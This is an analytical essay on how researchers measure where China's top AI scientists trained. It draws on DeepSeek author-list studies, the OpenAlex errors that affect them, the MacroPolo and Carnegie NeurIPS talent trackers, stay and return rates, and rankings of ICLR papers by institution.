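# Yiqin Fu and the question of where China's AI researchers were trained

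## Who Yiqin Fu is, and what "where a researcher comes from" means

Yiqin Fu is a political scientist and law student at Stanford University who writes in English and Chinese about technology, innovation and relations between the United States and China. An open question in that field is where the researchers behind China's leading AI models trained. Companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba now build some of the world's most capable models. US visa policy has some influence over China's progress if most of their researchers studied at American universities, but much less if most never left China. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) describe the American worry that the United States may be training people who will build its main rival's AI.

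The answer depends partly on what "comes from China" means, and researchers have used the phrase in several ways.

### Fu's work

Fu is studying for a law degree (J.D.) and a doctorate in political science. Her doctoral research is on the political economy of technological innovation, with statistical methodology as a second field, according to *Yiqin Fu*, a profile by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, from her time as a visiting scholar there. At Carnegie she worked on US AI policy. She has also held research fellowships at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at AI Futures, where she worked on the governance of open-source technology and on policy workshops for technical people in Africa and Latin America. Earlier she was a research associate at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center. The Economist and MIT Technology Review have quoted her.

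Fu says on her site that she codes in Python and R "to tell data stories", keeps a blog in Chinese and writes for the Financial Times' Chinese edition. The English posts on China that she lists there date from 2018 to 2023. Many are quantitative, covering topics such as regional inequality in Chinese college admissions, the quality of six machine-translation services, countries' voting records at the United Nations, and attitudes to science and surveillance in 49 countries.

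A post about Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, gives a fair idea of Fu's method. In *The Hinton Intellectual Dynasty*, Fu (2023) used Wikipedia and a genealogy site to trace Hinton's family back past his great-great-grandfather, the logician George Boole. She found lords and barons among his earlier ancestors and asked how many an average person would find eight or ten generations back, since the discovery means little without that baseline. She also warned that Wikipedia's coverage leans towards rich countries, the present and whatever interests its editors. Both cautions apply to counts of AI researchers, which include only people who have left a public trace.

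Fu's way of explaining Chinese technology is clearest in *The Unintended Consequences of China Leapfrogging to Mobile Internet* (2021), which starts from the fact that Chinese users reach the internet mainly through mobile apps. In English-speaking countries, people first used the web on desktop computers, and Google grew by indexing pages so they could find them. In China, people came online through a handful of "super-apps", which didn't depend on search engines for readers and benefited from keeping their content closed. WeChat, which by Fu's account holds the vast majority of China's original writing, allows no external links and keeps its articles out of Google and Baidu. Articles there are hard to find again after a day or so, which gives writers little reason to produce anything meant to last.

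The history behind the premise is accurate. *Why Are Chinese Websites Stuck in 2003* (The World of Chinese, 2023) reports, using Pew figures, that 35% of China's population used a PC in 2002 and 40% in 2007, less than half the American rate, and that most people could go online only in internet cafes.

The obvious rival explanation is censorship. Roach (2023) argued that China had counted on abundant data and weak privacy protection to give it an edge in AI, but that large language models benefit from a free flow of ideas, which leaves the country's leaders with a dilemma. Fu had argued two years earlier, about search rather than AI, that censorship was not the main problem. She reasoned that even if China had relaxed its speech rules, the apps would still have refused a new search company access. Her best evidence is Google, which does not censor Chinese results and still cannot find the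 WeChat article a friend has mentioned. This is good evidence that the apps' restrictions are enough to hide text, but weaker evidence about how much text censorship stops people from writing, since no search engine could reveal that.

Fu's post, which appeared before ChatGPT, bears on language models even though they are not its subject. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the open web, and text inside a closed app like WeChat is hard for anyone but its owner, Tencent, to collect. The post matters here for its style of explanation. Fu looked for the cause in the order in which products arrived and in what companies stood to gain, and she was open about where she was guessing. For instance, she suggested that instant messaging might make up 90% of Chinese employees' communication, but first said that she had no data on this. She then asked how to design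 an experiment to test her idea that a workplace without email makes it harder to make contacts with strangers.

She also wrote that she found strikingly little substantive content on the Chinese-language internet, and that the reason was "most certainly not a lack of talent". She was referring to writers, not AI researchers. Her site includes a 2023 post called "The Ever Changing Theories of China and AI", but none of the titles there are about where AI researchers trained. The people who have measured that are mainly at Carnegie, the Paulson Institute and Stanford.

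### Four facts behind one word

Academic papers list their authors' names and usually their institutions at the time of writing, but not their nationalities. To estimate how many authors come from China, researchers usually use the country of each author's first degree, which Sheehan and Zhuang call "a rough proxy for country of origin". In this usage, a *Chinese-origin researcher* is someone who took a first degree in China, regardless of nationality.

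A researcher might take a first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earn a doctorate in the United States, and then work for an AI company in Beijing. This career is ordinary, but the label for where the researcher comes from depends on which of these facts a study records.

| Fact recorded | How the invented researcher counts | Whom the measure misplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Probably Chinese, though nothing in the career proves it | People who have changed citizenship; the fact is seldom public in any case |
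| Place of first degree | Chinese-origin | Chinese citizens who left for university at 18; foreigners who studied in China |
| Place of doctorate | US-trained | People who learned the trade in a company, or never took a doctorate |
| Present employer | Working in China | Students, interns and anyone who has moved since the paper came out |

The same person's first degree, doctorate and present employer together make them a *returnee*, a Chinese-origin researcher who studied or worked abroad and then moved back to China. A newspaper could accurately describe this career as a success for Chinese schooling, a product of American graduate education, or a loss to the American labour market.

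Yang Zhilin is a real person with almost exactly this career. Yang finished a first degree at Tsinghua in 2015, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models. Yang was on Sheehan and Zhuang's starting list of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were working at US institutions in 2019. A count by employer would have put Yang in the American column that year and in the Chinese column four years later, but a count by first degree or by doctorate would have stayed the same.

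Journalists often use birthplace, which is closer to nationality but no easier to find out. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, reported that all 11 were immigrants educated in other countries and that seven were born in China. Their source was an internal memo. A researcher working from public papers would have had to infer birthplace, and a count based on first degrees would have missed someone who left China as a child.

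The number of top AI scientists credited to China depends on whether we count where they work or where they come from. In *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists*, Peng reported on a ranking of the world's top 100 AI scientists in which half were working in China and another ten were "of Chinese origin" and working in the United States. China's count is therefore 50 by workplace and at least 60 by origin.

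*Domestically trained* is the strictest of these labels, and the one that matters most for the claim that China no longer needs foreign universities. It describes someone who, as far as the record shows, has studied and worked only at institutions in China. The definition follows work on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model unsettled financial markets in January 2025. *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), used the publications, citations and affiliations of the 223 authors on five DeepSeek papers to identify those "trained and affiliated exclusively at Chinese institutions". A 2026 update from the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, referred to authors who had spent their "entire recorded careers" at such institutions. The word "recorded" is important because someone who spent a summer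 in a California laboratory would still count as domestically trained if the visit produced no paper and did not appear on a public CV.

Even a full record can be hard to classify. College Towns' blog post *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Study* discusses Zhenda Xie, an author on one of DeepSeek's papers, who was educated entirely in China but interned at Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing. Xie is domestically trained by geography, but someone interested in how American know-how reaches Chinese companies might well decide otherwise. The returnee label is also imprecise, because it covers both someone who spent a year as a visiting student and someone who spent a decade working at Google, and they presumably bring home different things.

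### Why researchers count authors, and whom they miss

Nobody outside these companies has a list of their staff with CVs. An Asia Times article on DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models said that specific information about the Chinese engineering teams "remains scarce", and it had to rely on research papers and press reports. Outsiders therefore use the *author list*, the names on a model's technical paper, as a proxy for the staff who built the model. They look up each name in publication databases and on personal pages to piece together the person's career. The Hoover Institution used this method to trace the education, jobs and international moves of more than 200 DeepSeek authors.

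An author list has an advantage over a general survey of the profession because it ties particular people to a particular model. No such list exists for the world's AI researchers as a whole, so researchers sample from conference papers instead. They choose a selective conference to account for quality. MacroPolo's *The Talent*, a study of the growth and movement of Chinese AI talent, faulted most earlier attempts to map the field for relying on quantity, ignoring differences in skill and looking at a single moment. Researchers usually choose NeurIPS, a leading yearly machine-learning conference. For its Global AI Talent Tracker, the Paulson Institute sampled 675 authors from the 2019 meeting, which accepted about a fifth of the papers submitted, and recorded where each had taken a first degree, gone to graduate school and found work.

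Acceptance at NeurIPS is a workable filter for identifying "top researchers". KrASIA reported that the conference received 21,575 papers in 2025, 38% more than the year before, and accepted 5,290, still only about one in four. But as the number of accepted papers grows, more people qualify, so a comparison between years is partly between groups of different sizes.

Both methods miss people. Engineers who keep thousands of chips running or clean the training data may do as much for a model as the person who designed its architecture, and many of them never publish. Companies also decide whom to credit, and someone whose work a company wants to keep secret will not appear at NeurIPS. Among those who do appear, the chief designer and a student who ran a few tests count equally in a head count. The gap between authors can be very wide. Stanford HAI found that the 265 people on the system card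 of OpenAI's o1 model, a document about the model's abilities and risks, had an average of 4,403 citations each but a median of only 338, mostly because of a few famous names.

Students also make it hard to separate training from employment. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that the team included doctoral candidates in their fourth or fifth year, according to Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*. Such a student may list a university as their affiliation on one paper and the company on the next, without changing where they work. Some will go abroad after graduating, so "domestically trained" will describe only the first part of their careers.

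Missing records are the easiest of these problems to measure. In the Hoover Institution's 2026 update, the DeepSeek author pool had grown to 356 people, but affiliations were available for only 271. Depending on where the other 85 trained, the true share of domestically trained authors could fall anywhere in a 24-percentage-point range, even if every known career is correct. In the earlier set of 223 authors, affiliations were missing for 22, or about 10%.

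The people missing from the data may differ from those in it. Junior engineers with no publications and no English-language web page have probably spent less time abroad than their published colleagues, in which case author lists understate the share of a Chinese laboratory's staff who trained entirely in China. Unrecorded internships and exchange years have the opposite effect, because they make researchers with international experience appear to have trained only in China. Staff records would resolve the question, but the companies have not released them.

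## Domestic graduates and returnees in China's leading AI labs

The case that China now trains its own frontier AI researchers rests largely on DeepSeek. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, took both his degrees at Zhejiang University. College Towns quotes him as saying that nobody on the team behind the company's V2 model had come back from overseas and that "they are all local". Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, checked the careers of the people named on the company's papers and concluded that China has "a robust pipeline of homegrown talent". The evidence mostly supports them, although the career records are much less reliable than the percentages based on them make it seem.

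### What the 2025 study counted

Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a catalogue that groups academic papers by author and records the institutions listed on them, to trace the researchers named on the five papers DeepSeek released between January 2024 and early 2025. They then put each researcher's institutions in date order, which could show, for example, a move from China to the United States and back.

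Of the 223 authors, eleven had no OpenAlex profile and ten had profiles that listed no institutions, which left 201 with known careers. (The 201 is consistent with a starting total of 222, the total in the paper's breakdown of authors by number of papers.) Of the 201, 111 (55.2%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions.

*Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), the Stanford HAI brief on the same data, uses the 211 authors with a profile for citations and the same 201 as the paper for careers. The brief and the paper differ on the share of authors with any Chinese affiliation, which is 89% in the brief and 98% (197 of 201) in the paper. Dividing 197 by all 222 names gives 89%, so the brief probably treated authors with no known career as having no tie to China.

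Forty-nine of the 201 researchers had a US affiliation at some point. The affiliation lasted one year for 31 of them, two to four years for nine, and five or more years for another nine. Nineteen people started in China, went abroad and returned, which was the most common route. Eleven started in the United States and ended in China, while seven moved from China to the United States and stayed. Fifteen of the 49 still listed an American institution in 2025, so at most 34, or 69%, had moved to China. That fits the "nearly 70%" in Zegart and Johnston's summary of the paper.

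A longer stay in the United States did not seem to make people more likely to remain there. Three of the nine long-stayers (33%) still had an American affiliation, against 12 of the other 40 (30%). But with only nine long-stayers, one person changes the first figure by 11 points, so the comparison could miss a fairly large effect.

The sample included only people named on a Chinese company's paper, so the 69% is also not a return rate for Chinese researchers in America. Someone who left Tsinghua for a doctorate at Stanford and then spent a career at Google had almost no chance of being included. To estimate a stay rate, a study has to choose its people before anyone knows where they will end up.

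### The 2026 update and the authors nobody could trace

In June 2026 Johnston and Zegart added the papers on two newer models, V3.2 and V4. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of the update, the earlier findings "hold" and most "have sharpened". In the table below, the ranges and the percentages for US affiliations are calculated from the published counts.

| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
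|---|---|---|
| Authors listed | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55.2% of known) | 145 (53.5% of known) |
| Possible share among all listed authors | 49.8% to 59.6% | 40.7% to 64.6% |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24% of known) | 80 (30% of known) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |
| Core team members with only Chinese affiliations | 14 of 28 known | 10 of 31 |

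The share of DeepSeek authors with purely Chinese careers fell by 1.7 points in a year. Among 271 people, that is about five, too few to show that DeepSeek is turning to returnees.

The 85 authors without known affiliations matter far more. If none of them trained only in China, the true share is 145 out of 356, or 40.7%. If all of them did, it is 230 out of 356, or 64.6%. The same calculation for 2025 gives a range of 49.8% to 59.6%, so the true share could since have risen by almost 15 points or fallen by about 19. It would have stayed at 55.2% if about 52 of the 85, or three in five, had trained only in China.

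That is quite plausible if the missing authors are mostly junior. The ten whose profiles listed no institutions in 2025 averaged 4.4 publications and 8.6 citations. Zegart and Johnston took them to be early in their careers, but nobody has checked where they trained.

The update again found that time spent in the United States did not predict whether authors stayed there. Thirteen authors had been there for five years or more, and most had returned. Among all authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

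### Careers that belong to two people

OpenAlex has to determine which papers by "Y. Wang" are by the same person. This is especially hard for Chinese names, because names written with different characters often look identical in the Latin alphabet. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) tested the catalogue on 900 scholars in China whose papers they had identified separately. Eighty-seven had more than one OpenAlex identity and 72 had none. Precision, meaning the share of the papers in a person's record that are theirs, was "not high" for China, the United States or Europe. Such errors were still being reported in 2026. In *Significant errors in author information*, Augustyn (2026) told OpenAlex's user forum about a record that seemed to combine an author with a biomedical researcher.

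The DeepSeek data seem to have the same fault. The American institutions in the authors' records include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and ORCID, which issues ID numbers to researchers. These are unlikely affiliations for people who build language models. The data also list Liang among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States.

Other researchers' records conflict with CVs that Ryan Allen, a scholar of international education, looked up by hand for College Towns. OpenAlex lists Zhenda Xie, who studied only in China, as having spent eight years at UCLA and Optica, an optics society. The 2025 study counts Peiyi Wang as someone who went to the United States and stayed, with a post at Boston College, but Wang has a Peking University doctorate and was a core contributor to R1. An unrecorded visit abroad might explain one or two such conflicts, but it can hardly explain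 why a core member of a Chinese lab is recorded as living in the United States.

The catalogue can list a researcher who never left China with someone else's American employer if it merges two people's records, and it can miss a real stay abroad if it splits one person's record in two. The conflicts above are all merges, so 55% is more likely to be too low than too high, and some of the 49 American careers are probably not real. If so, the claim about homegrown talent is stronger, and the claim that American universities trained a large part of DeepSeek's staff is weaker.

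Zegart and Johnston also used citation counts to argue against the idea that DeepSeek's researchers were inexperienced. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations in 2025, fewer than the median of 338 for OpenAI's o1 system card, but the median for DeepSeek's 31-person core team was 501. By 2026 the medians had risen to 681 for all DeepSeek authors and 1,200 for the core team. (The update gives the core team's earlier median as "roughly 700", which does not match the 2025 paper.) The Hoover Institution attributes the rise partly to the attention that DeepSeek's own 2025 papers received. Everyone listed on the R1 paper gets credit for every citation to it, so the later figures are a poor guide to how experienced these people were when DeepSeek hired them.

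Both studies also found that authors with American experience had the most citations, an average of 4,108 in the update. The gap may well be partly real, since good students have a better chance of a place abroad. But a record that wrongly gives a researcher a namesake's American employer also includes the namesake's citations, so bad matching alone would produce some of the gap.

### Who leads, and who taught them

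Of the 197 people listed on the V3 paper, 30 worked only on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance. Where these people studied is weak evidence of where China gets its AI expertise. The R1 paper is more useful because it names 18 core contributors.

Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, looked up those 18 people, along with the leading contributors to two of DeepSeek's image models and several people who had left. His group had 31 people, by coincidence the same number as Zegart and Johnston's core team, who are credited on every paper. He found degrees for 22. Twenty had degrees only from China, counting one doctorate from Hong Kong. The exceptions were Zizheng Pan, who took a doctorate at Monash University in Australia and interned at Nvidia, and Xingchao Liu, who took one at the University of Texas at Austin. Even if all nine people he couldn't trace had foreign degrees,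 65% of the group would still have only Chinese ones. Allen counted only degrees, so he left out shorter stays such as one student's visit to Stanford.

The OpenAlex figures make the core team look much more international, with only ten of 31 members having purely Chinese careers in 2026, a lower share than among all authors. But anyone on all seven papers must also have been on the first five, so if the core team still has 31 members, they should be the same people. In 2025, 14 of them had purely Chinese careers, so at least four would have had to gain a foreign affiliation in little more than a year while still writing papers for DeepSeek. Changes in OpenAlex's records seem a more likely explanation than changes in their careers. Allen's sample is small, but it is better evidence about the people at the top, and it broadly supports Liang's account.

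Returnees hold the top jobs at some of DeepSeek's rivals. Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot AI, worked at Facebook AI Research and Google Brain and co-wrote two papers that influenced the development of large language models, according to 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg article. When Yang's doctoral supervisor told an Apple executive that Yang was going home, the executive suggested that he work for Apple in Beijing. Yang started Moonshot instead, and the company raised money in summer 2026 at a valuation of $35 billion. Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, moved to Tencent and became its chief AI scientist, KrASIA reported.

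Head counts miss the influence that a single returnee can have. A lab could hire 199 domestic graduates and one returnee like Yang, and a head count would put it at 99.5% domestically trained. Yet the returnee might choose what the other 199 work on, and might know from experience which ideas had already failed at Google. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports that returnees boost the people they work with in China, which suggests that this influence matters. The finding covers all the sciences, so the size of the effect in AI is unknown.

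Foreign training could also reach domestic graduates through their teachers. Allen could identify 13 of the DeepSeek team's supervisors and mentors, and eight of them had taken all their degrees in China. Of the other five, one had a doctorate from Tokyo, one from Singapore and three from American universities. Allen had expected to find that the supervisors had studied in the West. The sample is small because it includes only supervisors whom the researchers named in their online biographies.

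Three of those eight domestically educated mentors had worked at Microsoft Research Asia. Baining Guo, who studied at Cornell and is one of the five with foreign degrees, had also worked there. Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, earned a doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University in a joint programme with the same laboratory. Excluding those who worked at Microsoft, only five of the 13 mentors studied and worked entirely within Chinese institutions.

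Most of DeepSeek's young engineers didn't study at American universities, but some trained at Microsoft's laboratory in China. Allen thinks the link between that laboratory and DeepSeek is strong, though he doesn't say how many of DeepSeek's staff spent time there. OpenAlex may not help much in counting them, because it lists Daya Guo at Microsoft Research in the United Kingdom.

### How far DeepSeek can stand for the rest

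There seems to be no comparable count for the teams behind Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM or ByteDance's Seed models. The nearest thing is the impression of Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who toured Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi and several other labs in spring 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he wrote that at all of them "a large proportion of the core contributors are active students". He contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which he said offer no internships. Lambert didn't count anyone or say where the students had studied before, and his hosts chose what to show him. A reader who worked at one of them replied that he had overlooked the rivalry between the labs because people preferred not to show it to a visitor.

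Labs have a good reason to rely on students. According to the blog Interconnected (2026), universities can't afford enough computing power for ambitious experiments, so supervisors lend their doctoral students to companies that can, and the companies let them publish. Moonshot and Tsinghua have written a paper together through this arrangement. Some of the apparent success of Chinese universities therefore comes from training that students receive on the job in the labs.

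DeepSeek is probably not typical, because Liang set out to hire local graduates. The company holds recruitment events at Peking and Zhejiang universities. Its competitors also recruit abroad. KrASIA reported that ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou all had booths at the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego and hoped to attract returnees. ByteDance also has offices in San Jose and Seattle, so its staff need not return to China. If these efforts work, the share of domestically trained staff should be lower at those companies than at DeepSeek.

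One company is enough to show that a team made up mostly of domestic graduates can build a frontier model, but not to estimate what share of China's frontier researchers trained at home. The Qwen, Kimi and GLM teams also publish papers with long author lists, so someone could learn much more by checking a few hundred CVs by hand, as Allen did for 31.

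## The share of AI researchers who come from China

Conference papers give a broader view of the field than DeepSeek, which is one company. In 2025, 57% of a large sample of NeurIPS authors had earned their first degree in China, and 41% worked there. At ICLR, a similar conference held the following April, Chinese institutions accounted for 44% or 28% of the papers, depending on the counting method. These figures measure where people first studied, where they work now, and which institutions get credit for their papers, so none of them alone is "China's share of AI research".

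The South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* takes its title from a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who, partly in jest, added together mainland China, Hong Kong, Singapore and "the many Chinese-American researchers". His count mixes the location of employers with the ancestry of employees.

### The MacroPolo tracker, 2019 to 2022

MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's in-house think tank, did most of the early counting of AI researchers from China. Its *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019) estimated that the number of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from a Chinese university grew from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 a decade later. About three quarters of all such authors from that decade were working outside China, and 85% of those were in the United States. These were rough estimates, with a margin of 19% either way on the number abroad.

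The first Global AI Talent Tracker followed in June 2020, using the sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. Chinese-origin researchers made up 29% of the sample. According to MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), 34% of them were in China and 56% were in the United States. Among those who had finished graduate study in the United States, 88% had stayed to work and 10% had returned to China.

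By NeurIPS 2022 the Chinese-origin share had reached 47%, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, published in March 2024. American institutions still employed more of these researchers than any other country's, but they depended more heavily on Chinese graduates than in 2019. WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, a syndicated New York Times story, reported that 38% of the top researchers working in the United States had first degrees from China, up from 27% in 2019, and 37% had American ones, up from 31%. The one-point difference in 2022 is too small to mean much. The share with first degrees from all other countries changed more, falling from 42% to 25%.

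MacroPolo closed in 2025. A web page labelled version 3.0 still offers newer figures under the old name, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, and anyone looking for the original may well find this page first. It gives the share of China-educated researchers who work in China as 11%, down from 16% in 2019. MacroPolo's tracker gave 34% for 2019, so the page is not a reliable continuation of the series.

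### The 2025 counts

Damien Ma, who ran MacroPolo, and Binyi Yang produced the tracker's real successor, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2026. It uses authors from NeurIPS 2025, which had 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers. (The paper count is higher than KrASIA's 5,290, probably because it includes the conference's smaller tracks.) Ma and Yang's sample has 10,280 people, about 15 times as many as the first tracker's. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) explains that the career histories come from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter the information themselves. Ma and Yang processed the data with AI coding tools and had people check the results.

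The Economist also analyzed the same conference. Its figures below come from City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* and from 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article by Ma.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, MacroPolo | 2022, Carnegie | 2025, Carnegie | 2025, The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% | 51% |
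| Working in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% | 37% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% | – |
| China-educated authors who work in China | 34% | – | 57% | 69% | nearly 70% |

Carnegie's 2022 figure for the United States is four points higher than MacroPolo's, although Ma and Yang describe their method as the same. The American share fell by 12 points from Carnegie's baseline but by only eight from MacroPolo's. China's share rose by about 13 points from either baseline. The two counts for 2025 also differ by more than chance would explain if their samples were of similar size, perhaps because they treat people with incomplete records differently. Both still show China's share of the workforce more than tripling in six years.

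China's lead over the United States is less certain than its growth. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the exact shares as 40.6% for China and 34.2% for the United States. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about one point, too small for chance to explain a gap of more than six. But the sample includes only authors with full career histories, and the other 15,397 may differ. If the United States led among them by a little over four points, the two countries would be level overall. That could happen if, for example, staff at American companies fill in their OpenReview profiles less often than students at Chinese universities do.

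The figures for where researchers work also include students. The first tracker counted graduate students at the institution where they were enrolled, and Ma and Yang kept its method. City AM reported that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with about 30% in the West. A large part of China's 41% may therefore be doctoral students who have not yet chosen where to work.

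China came to depend less on foreign universities, but no fewer Chinese researchers went to the United States. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the United States rose by about 60% and the number of Chinese-origin researchers outside China almost doubled, but America's share fell because the number working in China more than tripled.

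Ma and Yang's Carnegie figures include a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Within rounding, these are the number of people in the sample who work in each country minus the number who took a first degree there. They therefore cover moves made over whole careers, some of them decades ago, not just moves made in 2025.

The same applies to the 30 to 1 ratio that The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) led with. For every 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, there was one American-origin researcher in China. But the sample contained more than four times as many Chinese-origin researchers as American-origin ones, so a Chinese-origin researcher was about seven times as likely to be in the United States as an American-origin one was to be in China. That is still a large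 imbalance, and foreigners are rare in Chinese AI. Carnegie's percentages imply that only 2% to 5% of researchers working in China took their first degree elsewhere, compared with about two thirds of those in the United States.

NeurIPS authors are a poor guide to the size of the profession. 凤凰网 cites a count by Digital Science, a research-data company, of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 among NeurIPS authors. NeurIPS authors may not represent the staff of the leading American labs either. The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, while 38% of US-based NeurIPS authors in 2022 had a Chinese first degree. But according to a leaked list, 50% of the first recruits to Meta's superintelligence lab were Chinese.

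### Why most of the 2019 group stayed

The first tracker had found 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where those researchers were working in late 2025 to see whether they had left America, as one might expect if China now keeps more of its researchers and attracts more of them back.

Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. Most of the company researchers were at one of seven very large companies, including Google and Nvidia. The ten who went to China included two start-up founders (one of them Yang Zhilin), two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities.

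With only 100 people, the true stay rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%, though even 79% is high. Sheehan and Zhuang put the long-run rate for Chinese researchers who came to America for doctorates at around 90%, so six years of visa trouble and suspicion seem to have made little difference to this group. However, some of the people counted as staying at US institutions may have left the country. The first tracker assigned institutions to countries by their headquarters, and if Sheehan and Zhuang did the same, someone who moved to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed.

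The stay rate can be 87% even while the return rate rises, because the two rates cover different groups. The 100 were all in America in 2019, so they include nobody who had gone home before then or who arrived later. If another 200 Chinese-origin researchers finished American doctorates after 2019 and 60 of them went straight back to China, the return rate among new graduates would be 30%, and the stay rate of the 2019 group would still be 87%.

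The 30% figure is invented, but it may be close to the real return rate. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 30% of the AI researchers around them went back to China. One student's impression is weak evidence, but City AM's report of The Economist's analysis provides a better basis for an estimate. Nearly 70% of China-educated authors were in China in 2025, and around 60% had stayed there for further study. If all of those who stayed to study were still there, the other nine or ten percentage points were people who had returned from abroad, or roughly a quarter of the 40% who left. The return rate was higher if some of the home-trained researchers later left. In the 2019 sample, only 10% had gone back after graduate study in the United States.

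By a rough calculation from these figures, China gained more from people who never left than from people who returned. In 2019, 34% of Chinese-origin researchers were in China. With a return rate of 10%, about 27% must have stayed for graduate school. By 2025, about 60% had stayed. If the return rate had remained at 10%, about 64% of Chinese-origin researchers would have been in China, rather than about 69%. By this estimate, about 30 points of the 35-point rise came from people who never left and about five from a higher return rate. The exact split is uncertain because the calculation combines two studies and treats all foreign graduate schools like American ones, but returnees would have to be far more numerous than estimated here to account for most of the change.

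That fits what Sheehan and Zhuang suspected. They saw little sign that researchers already in America were leaving, but some sign that fewer were coming.

Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* reports on a study that found the number of scientists in all fields moving back to China from overseas rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. This number would have risen even if each scientist's chance of returning had stayed the same, because many more Chinese scientists were abroad by 2022.

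Recent rates also need caution because any snapshot of the field includes many people at the start of their careers. The *China AI Atlas*, an unsigned data project, estimates that the number of new doctorates per year in its sample of AI researchers with Chinese affiliations grew from 164 in 2015 to 1,480 in 2025. Some researchers now in China will leave for postdoctoral posts, and some now abroad will return after a few years at an American company, so the 69% could rise or fall.

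### One conference, three rankings

Papers are also hard to count by institution because most have several authors and often several institutions. Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist at Seattle Children's Hospital, ranked institutions in three ways by their papers at ICLR 2026. The conference accepted 5,355 papers, 27.4% of the valid submissions.

Under *whole counting*, every institution on a paper gets one full point. *First-author counting* gives one point to the lead author's institution only. *Fractional counting* divides one point among all the institutions. Two invented papers can illustrate the difference. The first has authors at Tsinghua (where the lead author works), Peking University, Alibaba and Stanford, and the second has authors only at MIT.

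| Method | Points for China | Points for the US | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| First-author | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Fractional | 0.75 | 1.25 | 37.5% |

Whole counting favours countries whose institutions often write papers together. In Lopushanskyy's ranking, whole counting gave mainland China about 44% and the United States about 32%, and a chart of this result went viral in May 2026. Adding Hong Kong's 7.7% would take China's share past half. Under fractional counting, mainland China and the United States were nearly level, at 28.1% and 28.3%.

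The counting method explains only part of the drop from 44% to 28%. The 44% is a share of the top 50 institutions' total, while the fractional figures seem to cover many more institutions, since China and the United States together make up 76% of the whole count but only 56% of the fractional one. The ratio between the two countries is a fairer comparison. China had about 1.4 points for each American point under whole counting and almost exactly one under fractional counting. Even that ratio may partly reflect the top-50 cut-off, which leaves out smaller universities.

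Counting only first authors changed the order less. Tsinghua's total fell from 332 papers to 174, but it remained first, and Chinese universities kept the top four places. Tsinghua researchers were first authors on about half of the university's papers. The first-author count is probably the most useful of the three for judging who sets the direction of research, although the first author of a machine-learning paper is often a student working on a supervisor's idea.

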